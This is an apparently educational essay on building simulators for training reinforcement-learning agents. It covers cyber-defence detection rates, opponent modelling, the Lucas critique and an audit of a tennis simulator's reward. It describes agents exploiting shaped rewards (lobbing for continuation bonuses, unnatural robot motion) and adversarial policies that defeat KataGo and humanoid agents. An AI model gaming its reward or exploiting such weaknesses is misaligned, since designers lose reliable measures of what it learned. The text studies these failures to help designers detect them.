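In cyber-defence, attackers try to stay hidden, so the designer has to decide both what they do and how often the defender sees them. CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, simulates an organisation's computer network in which a defending agent and an attacker take turns. Its second public challenge supplied scripted attackers, including one that knows the network and heads straight for the most valuable server and another that explores machine by machine. A defender can do well by working out from the first few moves which script it faces, but this skill would be of little use against an attacker who follows neither.

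By default, the defender in this version of CybORG sees every action the attacker takes. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) instead gave each type of action a chance of detection, using values they considered realistic, including 50% for adding a user account, 15% for starting a process and 5% for opening a new session. The agent's performance depended on these probabilities, and they warn that an agent may fail on a real network if the values are wrong.

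A simulator's detection rate can change what a defender learns. At a detection rate of 5%, an attacker has a 60% chance of opening ten sessions without an alert. At 15% the chance falls to 20%, and at 50% to about one in a thousand. A defender that always sees the attack can wait for an alert and then respond, so it has no reason to learn to inspect machines that appear normal. That may be the most useful habit when alerts are rare.

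Oesch and colleagues also propose giving the agent alerts from simulated detectors, each with its own chance of missing an attack or raising a false alarm. In a test with ten subnetworks and 100 million training steps, an agent that used these alerts did better than one with CybORG's original observations. This shows that the new format works, but the test used a perfect detector, so it doesn't show whether the agent can cope with missed attacks.

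Designers also set by hand the chance that an attack succeeds. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) adds software patching to CybORG. Each machine has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an attack on it fails. The score starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 each time the defender patches the machine. It falls by 0.35 each time the attacker tries to break in or gain more control. This drop represents what the attacker learns, and it also keeps the defender from relying on patches alone.

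The balance between these two numbers determines whether patching can protect a machine permanently. Suppose the defender patches a machine four times before the first attack, which brings the score to 1, and then patches it once after every attack. With the published numbers, each round lowers the score by 0.05, and the attacker has a 93% chance of getting in within ten attempts. If each attack lowered the score by 0.25 instead, the next patch would always bring it back to 1 and the attacker would never get in. An agent could then learn to patch one important machine forever, and the attacker's script would not switch to a different method.

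Tholl and colleagues found that an agent learned about equally well in the original and the extended simulator, so the extra actions didn't make training too difficult. This isn't evidence that the patch numbers are realistic. The researchers also point out that nobody uses agents trained in such simulators to defend working networks, and that moving an agent even to an emulated network of real software is a separate test.

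Real attackers also change their methods when a defence works. Oesch and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to practical use, because learning agents often fail in situations only slightly different from those they trained in. They suggest that testing a defender against the script it trained on is like testing a statistical model on its own training data. An easy improvement is to write several attackers with different aims and keep at least one out of training for testing.

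### Beating one bot

An experiment in the football simulator shows how narrow the lessons from a single opponent can be. Kurach and colleagues trained agent A against the built-in scripted team at medium difficulty. They then froze A, so that it stopped learning, and trained agent B against it. The results are averages over five repetitions:

| Match | Average goal difference |
|---|---|
| A against the scripted team | +4.25 |
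| B against A | +11.93 |
| B against the scripted team | −0.27 |

B had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to A, so it did not beat the scripted team as easily as it would have if strength were a single quantity. Raising the difficulty setting would not protect against this, because an agent that beats a faster version of the same team has still met only one style of play.

Training against scripts can nevertheless produce some realistic behaviour. In *How does AI play football?*, Scott, Fujii and Onishi (2021) trained agents in the same simulator against its easy, medium and hard teams. They saved five versions of each agent at different stages of training and had all 15 play each other in 50 round-robin tournaments, or 5,250 matches. The stronger agents' passing patterns were more like those of real footballers, with passes spread more evenly across the team.

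This resemblance is encouraging, but the comparison covers only passes and shots. The agent controlled one player at a time while written rules moved its teammates, so some of the team's passing pattern may come from those rules. Similar passing also doesn't show that the agents would have coped with a real defence.

### Replayed traffic

Developers of self-driving cars often test a driving policy, or planner, on recordings of real traffic. The other cars move as they did when they were recorded, so their behaviour is realistic as long as the test car does roughly what the original car did. If it does something else, the recorded cars don't react to the change.

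Suppose the test car changes lanes at 15 metres per second, 12 metres in front of a recorded car travelling at 18. In the replay, the recorded car hits it after four seconds. A real driver who braked gently, at one metre per second squared, would match the test car's speed after three seconds and still be 7.5 metres behind it. The replay therefore penalises a lane change that may have been acceptable, and a planner that learns from many such cases will become too cautious.

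The error can also go the other way. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car turn, the replayed car will slow down for the test car too, even if the test car arrives late or behaves aggressively. A planner could learn to count on other drivers giving way. Traders have a similar problem when they test a large order on past prices, because the recorded prices don't move in response to it.

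The driving benchmark nuPlan offers both replayed and reactive traffic. In its reactive mode, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. In a 2023 paper, Daniel Dauner and colleagues scored the human driver's recorded route as if it were a planner's. It received 94 points out of 100 in replayed traffic and 80 in reactive traffic.

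The human drove the same way in both tests. The recorded route fitted the cars that were really there, and it led to more conflicts once a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, moved those cars slightly differently. So the lower score reflects the formula as much as the driving. The model keeps cars from hitting the car in front, but it was never meant to cover everything drivers do, such as letting someone in. A planner that does well in both recorded and model-driven traffic is a better candidate for a road test than one that does well in only one of them.

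### Football models that average over opponents

Unlike a single recording, a fitted model can estimate what usually happens. In *A Markov Framework for Learning and Reasoning About Strategies in Professional Soccer*, Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2023) built such a model for each of 20 leading European teams. They used records of passes, dribbles, crosses and shots from two seasons to estimate how likely each team was to move the ball between areas of the pitch, lose it or score. Opponents appear only through their average effect on these probabilities. For instance, a pass into a crowded area has a low success rate because defenders usually intercept it.

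Van Roy and colleagues used the models to ask whether teams should take more long-range shots, which had become less common in professional football. Half of the teams would each score almost one extra goal per season if they shot 20% more often from the places where shooting beat passing. The calculation accounts for the extra shots being worse than a team's usual ones, but not for defenders moving closer to block them. That would make the shots less successful, though it might also leave space for a pass.

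The predicted gain of one goal is also small compared with the model's error. Its estimate of a team's goals per season was off by 14% on average, or about six goals. An error that affects both ways of playing equally would cancel in the comparison, so the predicted gain could still be correct. But the model leaves out the defenders' response, so it can't show that the effect of that response is smaller than one goal.

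A second analysis does let one side adapt. Van Roy and colleagues found areas that each team relied on in attack and calculated how much less likely it would be to score if the defence kept it out of them. At first, the attackers keep trying to reach the closed area and lose the ball. In the adapted versions they stop trying and use other areas, either in proportion to their old habits or in a way that keeps the same share of forward passes:

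| Reduction in scoring chances if the attackers | Barcelona | Bayern Munich | Chelsea | Real Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to reach the closed area | 15.7% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| Switch in proportion to their old habits | 2.8% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Switch but keep the same share of forward passes | 3.5% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 3.4% |

Even these simple changes remove about two thirds to four fifths of the benefit. A team that looked for its best alternative could do better still, so the estimates of the remaining benefit are probably too high. Van Roy and colleagues emphasise that adapting is difficult in practice, and a defence might keep more of the benefit for the first half of a match. They suggest preparing for a particular opponent with a model in which both teams make decisions.

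### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. Economists used equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas objected that the equations summarised decisions people had made under the old policies. A new policy would change people's expectations and therefore their decisions, so the equations would no longer hold.

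A standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In past records, unemployment was lower in years with higher inflation. If a government accepted permanently high inflation to keep unemployment low, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the benefit would disappear. An accurate estimate of the past relationship can therefore be a bad guide to the new policy.

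The same thing can happen in the tennis serving example. Suppose both players are in equilibrium, with the returner covering each side half of the time. The server then develops a better wide serve, which wins 80% of points instead of 70% when the returner guesses wrong, and still 50% when the returner guesses right. In a simulator where the returner still covers each side half of the time, the wide serve now wins 65% of points and the centre serve 60%, so an agent would learn to serve wide every time.

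A real returner would cover the wide side more. In the new equilibrium, the returner covers it 60% of the time, and the server uses the improved serve on only 40% of points, less than before. Serves in both directions win 62% of points. Much of the benefit comes from the centre serve, which works better because the returner is covering the wide side more. Relying on the simulator with the fixed returner would therefore lead the server to use the improved serve more often instead of less, even though the simulator's data described the old returner perfectly.

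Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what limits them, and to work out their behaviour from that. For a tennis simulator, this means specifying how often each serve wins against each guess and letting the returner choose which guess to make. These rates can come from data if the records show which way the returner moved. The simulator then outputs the returner's habits, which a designer can compare with real ones.

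The critique doesn't specify how large the response will be. People may not notice a small change, or they may take years to adjust. The fraud simulator PixSim missed much of the rise in recoveries after Brazil changed its regulations in 2026, and the mix of reported cases changed at the same time. Some of that change may have come from criminals responding to the new rules, but this can't be separated from other causes using the totals. A designer without better evidence can run the simulator with no response and with a full one, and see whether the recommended policy does well in both.

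### Learning opponents and their weaknesses

A learning opponent responds to the agent without a script. In the most common version, called self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Whenever the agent develops a predictable habit, training rewards its opponent for exploiting that habit. This method produced programs that play Go and chess better than any person.

But self-play doesn't remove every weakness. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues studied simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The team stopped the runner from learning any further and trained a new blocker against it. This kind of opponent is called an adversarial policy because it is trained only to make one particular agent fail. The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in positions that caused the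 runner to fall over. It won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

A 2023 paper by Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that this kind of attack also works against a very strong program, which answered the objection that the runners were not very good. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at settings that would beat any professional, although the adversary played Go badly by ordinary standards. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured the ring. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

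KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. A 2024 follow-up study tested this defence, a different type of neural network, and repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some of these defences protected against known attacks, but none withstood adversaries trained against the improved programs. Most of the new attacks still used rings of stones.

These adversaries could train for as long as needed against an agent that never changed, which few real opponents can do. The results are therefore a warning about attackers who can study a deployed agent at length, such as criminals probing a fraud filter. They are less relevant to a tennis player who meets a particular opponent twice a year.

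### When a fixed opponent is better

Training opponents that learn can take a lot of computation. Scott and colleagues mention that OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play, ran on thousands of graphics processors for months. The AlphaStar project trained a league of agents to play the video game StarCraft II, including some whose task was to find weaknesses in the others. Small simulators need far less computation. The tennis agent needed only about an hour of training, so adding a second learner would have been feasible.

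Agents that train together may also settle on conventions that no human shares. Two simulated drivers could learn to keep to the left and never crash, but either would be dangerous on a road where people keep to the right. Researchers at Facebook found a version of this problem in 2021 with Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances among seven players. An agent that had learned entirely by self-play was incompatible with agents that had learned from human games. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be safe against any opponent only in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. With more players or shared interests, the stand-ins therefore need some human data. This applies especially to simulated customers, who usually want the agent to succeed.

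Fixed opponents also make tests repeatable. If two agents improve together, each may keep winning about half of its matches, and the score won't show progress. A frozen opponent gives every version the same test. Scott and colleagues combined the two ideas by saving agents at several stages of training and rating them with TrueSkill, a system that estimates each player's strength from match results.

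A designer can therefore use different opponents for different purposes. A mixture of scripts, fitted models and earlier versions of the agent gives variety in training. A separate frozen set that the agent has never faced gives a stable score. The designer can also freeze the agent, train a new opponent against it and report how far the agent's score falls. In the serving example, a player who goes wide on 90% of serves would drop from 61.6% against the original returner to 52% against the new one, while a player who mixes equally would stay at 60%.

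## Working out what the simulator rewards before training an agent

A fixed opponent lets the designer calculate what the simulator rewards before any agent trains in it, because the opponent's behaviour is set by a table of probabilities. For the tennis simulator, four short calculations from the printed tables are enough. All four set the modifiers to 1, which describes an opponent of skill 0.50 who is exactly as tired as the agent, in a short rally without pressure.

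### Step 1: which shots win points

The odds of each rally shot are known before training. A player who repeats one shot wins 56% of rallies with the neutral shot, 55% with the lob, and 52% with either the net approach or the aggressive groundstroke. An agent that maximized only its chance of winning would therefore hit neutral shots. A stronger or weaker opponent would not change this, because the same modifier applies to every shot.

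The best serve and return depend on the rally that follows. If the agent plays neutral shots from then on, it wins 67% of points with either flat serve and 64% with the kick serve. On return, it wins 57% with a block or a neutral return and 55% with an aggressive one. The block beats the neutral return by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

All four rally figures are above half, although Mohan calls an opponent of skill 0.50 "balanced". This alone doesn't prove that the table is biased, because the player about to hit the ball could have a small advantage even against an equal opponent. A fairer test covers whole points, with each side serving in turn.

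### Step 2: what a player without a strategy scores

The random player from the calibration check wins about 64% of points on serve and 54% on return. These add up to about 118%, whereas they would add up to 100% if the two players were evenly matched.

A player's win rates on serve and return add up to more than 100% with any mix of shots. A player who always chooses the shot with the lowest chance of winning (kick serves, aggressive returns and aggressive groundstrokes) still wins 61% of points on serve and 52% on return, so the total is never below 113%.

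A random player wins about 59% of points against the "balanced" opponent. It would win half against a copy of itself, so the "balanced" opponent is weaker than a random player.

### Step 3: what the shaped reward pays for

An agent maximises its reward, so the designer has to repeat the calculation with the reward in place of the win. With the basic values and the aggression bonuses, an aggressive shot earns 1.4 for a win and −0.8 for a loss, any other rally shot earns 1 or −1, and continuing earns 0.05. If w, l and c are a shot's chances of winning the point, losing it and continuing, the expected reward from repeating that shot until the rally ends is:

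reward per rally = (w × reward for winning + l × reward for losing + c × 0.05) / (w + l)

For the lob this is (0.06 − 0.05 + 0.89 × 0.05) / 0.11, or about 0.50. The table splits each total into its sources, with every figure rounded separately:

| Repeated shot | Rallies won | From winning and losing | From continuing | From aggression bonuses | Reward per rally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 55% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
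| Aggressive groundstroke | 52% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Neutral rally shot | 56% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Approach to the net | 52% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.17 |

The shot that wins most often ranks third in reward. Less than a fifth of the lob's reward comes from winning points. The rest is the continuation bonus, which adds up because a rally of lobs lasts about nine of the agent's shots. A bonus of 0.012 per shot would be enough to put the lob ahead of the neutral shot, and Mohan's bonus is four times as large.

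This order is less certain than the one in step 1 because it depends on which parts of the reward the calculation includes. Adding the bonus for winning long rallies raises the lob to about 0.6 and leaves the aggressive and neutral shots level at a little under 0.5. It is also unclear whether net approaches earn the aggression bonuses, because the printed formula gives them to "aggressive" actions, while a later passage lists net approaches among the tactics that earn a bonus. If they do, the net approach rises from 0.17 to 0.48 and takes second place.

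Discounting matters even more, but the table leaves it out. It shows the total reward for a rally, which is not exactly what Mohan's algorithm was built to maximise. The algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99, and a rally of lobs delays all the points after it. Over a long match with these basic rewards, always attacking would therefore be worth about twice as much as always lobbing.

### Other checks on a reward function

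Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function. A designer can carry out most of them without training an agent. The team applied the checks to 19 papers about self-driving cars. At least 13 of the papers used shaped rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a driver from moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those 13 papers closely, and none clearly separated the shaping from the true reward.

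One check is to take two outcomes that people would agree on how to rank, and see whether the reward function ranks them the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash a higher total reward.

A related check is to find the level of risk at which taking a gamble and declining it have the same expected reward. None of the nine reward functions required a car to crash less often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, although one was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

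Both checks are easy to carry out on the tennis reward. It fails the first, because always attacking earns more per rally than always playing neutral shots but wins fewer rallies. For the second, an ordinary shot that is certain to end the point breaks even if it wins half the time. An aggressive one breaks even at 36%, because a win adds 1.4 to the reward and a loss subtracts only 0.8. A coach could say whether a player should accept those odds.

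Designers can also add bonuses that guide the agent without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this works if every bonus equals the change in a score assigned to each state, with the new score multiplied by the discount factor. In tennis, the score could be a rough estimate of the chance of winning the point. A shot that raises the estimate from 50% to 60% would earn about 0.1, and the agent would lose that amount if the estimate fell back. The flat bonus of 0.05 per shot doesn't meet this condition because the agent never loses it, so a longer rally always earns more bonus.

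### Step 4: from points to matches

The last step turns chances per point into chances per match. *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match* (2026) describes the standard calculation. If p is the chance of winning the next point, then from any score:

chance of winning the match = p × (chance after winning the point) + (1 − p) × (chance after losing it)

Working backwards from the end of the match gives the chance at every score. For a single game, *Game, Set, Match* (2026) has an explicit formula. With q = 1 − p, it is:

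chance of winning the game = p⁴ × (1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ × p² / (p² + q²)

The server can win a game before deuce, with the opponent taking no more than two points, or after deuce, by gaining a two-point lead. If the server wins each point with probability p = 0.65, the probability of winning before deuce is 0.647. The probability of reaching deuce and then winning is 0.235 × 0.775 = 0.183, so the server wins 83% of games.

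The next table carries this through to sets and best-of-three matches. The trained agent's row starts from the point percentages that Mohan measured against an opponent of skill 0.50, and the other rows start from steps 1 and 2:

| Player | Points on serve | Points on return | Service games | Return games | Sets | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst shot every time | 61% | 52% | 76% | 55% | 88% | 96% |
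| Random shots | 64% | 54% | 82% | 59% | 94% | 99% |
| Trained agent | 65% | 53% | 83% | 56% | 94% | 99% |
| Best shot every time | 67% | 57% | 87% | 67% | 98% | 99.9% |

Even the worst possible player wins 96% of its matches, so you can't tell from the win rate whether an agent has learned anything. Mohan played 50 matches at each skill level, and the worst player would have about a 13% chance of winning 50 in a row.

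A test of 500 matches contains more than 50,000 points, enough to estimate the overall share of points won with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The best player's share is about three percentage points higher than the random player's.

### What the trained agent did

In its longest test, the trained agent won 491 of 500 matches (98.2%) against an opponent of skill 0.50. The measured point percentages imply about 495 wins, and the difference could be chance. By the calculation in step 2, a random player would do just as well, since both win about 59% of all points.

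The printed table also comes close to predicting the agent's results. With the agent's mix of serves, returns and rally shots, the table predicts that it wins 66% of points on serve and 54% on return, compared with the measured 65.0% and 52.6%. This calculation leaves out the modifiers for pressure and long rallies, which would lower the predictions a little. So the final program probably did use numbers close to the printed ones.

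No professional has comparable results. Novak Djokovic leads the career ranking in *Highest Total Points Won Percentage* with 55.3% of all points. The agent's advantage comes mainly from its returns:

- **Serve:** Jannik Sinner won 713 of his 775 service games in 2025, or 92%, according to Coombe (2025). A player would need about 72% of service points to do that, well above the agent's 65%.
- **Return:** Carlos Alcaraz had the best record on tour against first serves from 2023 to 2025, winning 35% of those points, as ATP Tour (2025) reports. Returners do better against second serves, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the agent's 53%, but the difference is far too large for second serves to explain.

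The random player wins an even larger share of return points than the agent, so these returns are due to the table rather than superhuman skill.

The way the agent plays is also unlike professional tennis. Mohan gives these ranges for professional men, describing them as approximate and without citing a specific source:

| Shot | Share of | Trained agent | Professional men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked return | Returns | 93.7–95.1% | 20–30% |
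| Aggressive return | Returns | 2.4–3.3% | 15–30% |
| Defensive lob | Rally shots | 60.5–63.5% | 5–15% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | Rally shots | 28.9–32.3% | 35–55% |
| Neutral rally shot | Rally shots | 6.8–8.0% | 30–50% |
| Approach to the net | Rally shots | 0.3–1.0% | 15–25% |

Most of the agent's reward came from bonuses rather than from winning points. Against the balanced opponent, the agent earned an average of 81.6 per match. Judging roughly from the length of the matches, about 19 of this came from winning more points than it lost, about 21 from the continuation bonus, and the remaining 41 or so from the other bonuses. When the opponent's skill rose from 0.35 to 0.55, the agent won fewer points, but its average reward rose from 81.3 to 84.5. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the matches also became 128 steps longer, which alone could add up to 6.4 in continuation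 bonuses.

### Whether the agent discovered a strategy

Of its four rally shots, the agent uses the lob most, followed by the aggressive groundstroke, the neutral shot and the net approach. This matches the order in step 3, whereas step 1 puts the neutral shot first and the aggressive groundstroke last. The two shots the agent uses most are also the two that gain most from the bonuses.

Mohan says the defensive style emerged from training, partly because the reward punishes lost points heavily and rewards won points only moderately. The printed reward doesn't fit this explanation, because it deducts at most 1 for a lost point and gives at least 1, often much more, for a won point. An earlier version had a penalty of 5 for a lost point, and its agent blocked 87% of its returns. Mohan reports that the mix of shots became balanced after the penalty was cut, but the final agent still blocked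 about 94%. A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that the block is the best return both for winning points and, if lobs follow, for earning reward.

The match with step 3 is not perfect. The same calculation slightly favours the kick serve, but the agent served flat and wide about 90% of the time. The flat wide serve comes out ahead only if flat serves earn the aggression bonuses, and the paper doesn't specify whether they do. Discounting should also have made attacking more attractive than lobbing. These calculations therefore can't prove why the agent lobs, and imperfect learning may be part of the reason.

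The preference for lobs is weak evidence about tennis because it depends on the continuation bonus, which Mohan added to speed up learning. If Mohan had set the bonus at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the lob would have fallen from first place to third in reward per rally, with no change to the simulated game. The preference therefore gives coaches no reason to teach the lob.

Training can still reveal things that a calculation for one rally misses. Fatigue builds up over a match and some bonuses depend on the score, so the best shot could vary with both. Training also tests the program. If a learned policy scores far above the calculated maximum, either the calculation or the code is wrong. Training is also the only way to find out whether a learning algorithm works. The designer would then compare the learned policy with the calculated one and report how much of the possible improvement over random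 play the algorithm achieved. Measured by points won, the tennis agent achieved almost none of that improvement.

### Results that the table can't explain

Some of Mohan's other results are impossible to reconcile with the printed numbers. With those numbers, a player who only lobs wins 55% of rallies, and every choice of shots in step 4 wins at least 96% of matches. Yet the baseline, a basic deep Q-network, chose lobs for 75.5% of its actions, which Mohan describes as a strategy of never taking risks, and lost 99 of its 100 matches.

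Mohan's figures for early training have the same problem. Mohan reports that agents trained against skill 0.50 from the start won 15% of matches, and that an agent starting out against skill 0.40 won 60%. According to the table, an agent that had learned nothing would win about 99% in both cases. Mohan also gives the average reward of a random policy as roughly 0, but winning points and continuing rallies should alone bring it close to 40 per match.

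The modifiers could explain such losses only if they worked strongly and permanently against the agent. If the agent were completely exhausted, the opponent completely fresh, and every win that fatigue takes away became a lost point, a player who lobs would win 38% of rallies. But under the printed rules both players tire at nearly the same rate. These runs more likely used an earlier program, such as version 1.0 with its unequal fatigue, although Mohan's summary describes the baseline as running in the same environment. Until someone repeats the runs with one version of the program, they are not good evidence that the dueling network or the gradual increase in difficulty was necessary.

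The paper is also inconsistent about whether long rallies are penalized. Mohan's list of fixes includes small penalties per step and, later, stronger ones, but he writes in the limitations section that rallies carry almost no penalty. The reward formula contains only the bonus. The size of the penalty matters for step 3 because 0.009 per shot would be enough to rank the aggressive groundstroke above the lob. Knox and colleagues found similar gaps in the driving papers. Only one of the ten they examined in detail fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an attempt.

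### Baselines to run first

A designer can fully audit a reward by hand only in a small simulator. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that manually checking whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. In a larger simulator, the designer can still run simple policies and record their scores, which usually takes minutes.

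A random policy should face the same opponents as the agent and be evaluated with the same measure, so that their scores are comparable. If the random policy scores close to the maximum, as in the tennis simulator, the designer needs a stronger opponent or a measure that leaves room for improvement. If two sides are supposed to be equal, the designer can give both the same policy and check that each wins half the time.

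**Constant policies** repeat one action whatever happens. With three serves, three returns and four rally shots, the tennis simulator has 36 of them, few enough to test them all. One should do nothing, if the simulator allows it. The Atari video game *Tennis* is a common test for learning agents. Its documentation by Farama, which maintains standard simulators, notes that an agent that does nothing never scores, because it has to press a button to serve. Doing nothing can also avoid a loss. The two-player version has a rule that keeps a player from stalling forever, and Farama warns that this rule makes the game no longer purely zero-sum, so one player's loss doesn't always equal the other's gain.

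Short scripts can test more complicated behaviour in the same way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards for a simulated humanoid robot meant to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two researchers who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the team also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained robots. The reward therefore failed to distinguish walking from rocking, and a designer could have discovered this without training an agent.

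**An exactly solved policy** is the best one possible under the simulator's probabilities. When the whole simulator is too large to solve, the designer can solve a simplified version, as step 1 does by setting the modifiers to 1. To include fatigue, the designer could divide each player's scale into 20 levels and count rallies up to 16 shots. An ordinary computer can easily handle the resulting 6,400 combinations. The solved policy's score serves as an upper reference point for the agent's score, as the best strategy's profit did in the lemonade-stand benchmark.

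The designer should solve the simulator twice, once for the true objective and once for the shaped reward with the discount factor the algorithm will use. If the two solutions choose different actions, the shaping bonuses have changed the task, and the designer can correct them before training.

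## How training exploits the simulator's errors, and how to test for it

Even when the reward is correct, wrong probabilities in the simulator can distort what an agent learns. The agent learns the policy with the highest simulated score, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator's errors inflate its score. Training therefore favours policies that benefit from those errors. Sometimes the resulting policy is absurd, as when simulated robots learn to slide along walls. More often it looks sensible, and the designer has to test whether it depends on an error.

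### Why the best-scoring policy is usually overrated

Suppose three tennis policies would each win 55% of points in reality. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If a designer picks the policy with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 56.7% on average, but the policy will still win only 55%.

This effect is the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average even if no estimate is biased, because the highest estimate is likely to contain a lucky error. The size of the shortfall depends on how far apart the options really are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options, measured in standard deviations of the error:

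| Gap between the true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1 because its simulation had an error. In the tennis example, a gap of 1 means the policies really win 53%, 55% and 57% of points. The designer would choose the best policy 73% of the time and overrate the choice by about 1.1 percentage points.

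The overestimate also grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good options and independent errors, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations on average. A learning agent in effect compares far more policies, because it picks an action separately in each situation. Many of those policies share errors, which limits the overestimate, but a designer can't assume it is small.

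Part of the error comes from luck in the simulated matches. Testing the chosen policy in new matches that weren't used to choose it removes this part. The rest comes from wrong numbers and missing mechanisms in the simulator, which affect the new matches in the same way.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value the designer would have expected beforehand. Suppose the true win rates of tennis policies vary around 55% with a standard deviation of one point, and the error still has a standard deviation of two points. The adjustment keeps one fifth of the distance from 55%, so an estimate of 60% becomes 56%. The designer needs to know how large the errors are to use this adjustment, and nobody has measured that for a table set by judgement. The adjustment also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged if they are all equally uncertain.

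### How far small errors can add up

A small error in one shot can affect everything that follows. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, puts a limit on the total effect. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state its assumptions:

- The simulator and the real system have the same situations, actions and discount factor γ.
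- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- In every situation, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R.
- In every situation, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ε_T, adding up the differences over all possible outcomes.

The expected return of any fixed policy then differs between the two by at most:

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / [2 × (1 − γ)²]

Suppose the simulator's rewards are right, but a lob loses the point 5% of the time in the simulator and 4.5% in reality, where the rally continues more often instead. Each of these two probabilities is off by 0.005, so ε_T is 0.01. With the tennis agent's discount factor of 0.99, the lemma's limit on the error is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. The highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma allows an error of about half that.

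Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the simulator misplace another ε_T of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced everything there was to misplace. Their corrected limit is:

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / [1 − γ × (1 − ε_T / 2)]

This gives 33.1 for the same lob. No general formula can give a smaller limit, because Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches it. The real system gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the simulator has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward from then on. With the lob's numbers, that chance is 0.5%, and the return is 100 in the real system but 66.9 in the simulator.

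Tennis has no such trap, because a new point follows every lost one. In an example with an endless series of rallies, the player only lobs and receives a reward of 1 for a won point, 0 for a lost point and 0.5 for every step in between. The change in the lob's losing rate would raise the expected return by about 0.2 out of 100. The corrected limit is more than a hundred times larger than this increase.

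The limit doubles for a policy trained in the simulator, because the simulator may score the policy that is best in reality too low and the one the agent learns too high, and these errors add up. The possible loss is then 66 with the corrected formula and 99 with the original, so neither formula helps to judge the tennis agent.

The formula shows that errors can do more damage when the discount factor is higher. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the possible return ten times larger, but the original limit on the effect of wrong probabilities becomes 110 times larger. The survey also describes a second version of the lemma for models learned from data. It uses the model's average error on the recorded behaviour and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from that behaviour. The tennis agent departs a long way, since it lobs far more often than professionals do.

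*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. A response error occurs when the simulator gives the wrong result for an action in situations the policy meets in reality. A state-displacement error occurs when the policy meets different situations in the simulator than in reality. If real lobs lose more often than the table allows, the simulator has a response error. If real opponents react to constant lobbing by moving forward and smashing the ball, and the simulator doesn't produce those situations, it also has a state-displacement error. A designer can find the response error by recording individual lobs, but has to watch someone who lobs all the time to find the state-displacement error.

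### A half-point change in the tennis table

Small errors matter most when they change which action is best. In the published tennis table, the neutral rally shot gives the best chance of winning a rally, at 56.3%. The lob is second, at 54.5%. Each lob has a 6% chance of winning the point and a 5% chance of losing it. If the chance of losing were 4.5%, the lob would win 57.1% of rallies and become the best shot. The two shots are equally good when the chance of losing is about 4.67%.

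Checking such a small difference takes a lot of data. To estimate a rate near 5% with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, a designer needs 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0025² = 7,600 lobs. If a player hits 300 rally shots in a match and one in ten is a lob, the designer has to record about 250 of the player's matches. Even with that much data, a difference of half a percentage point is only two standard errors.

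The same error in the table does not affect all shots equally:

| Repeated shot | Rallies won, published table | Rallies won if the shot loses half a point less often | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rally shot | 56.3% | 58.1% | 1.8 |
| Defensive lob | 54.5% | 57.1% | 2.6 |
| Approach to the net | 51.9% | 52.8% | 1.0 |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 51.6% | 52.5% | 0.8 |

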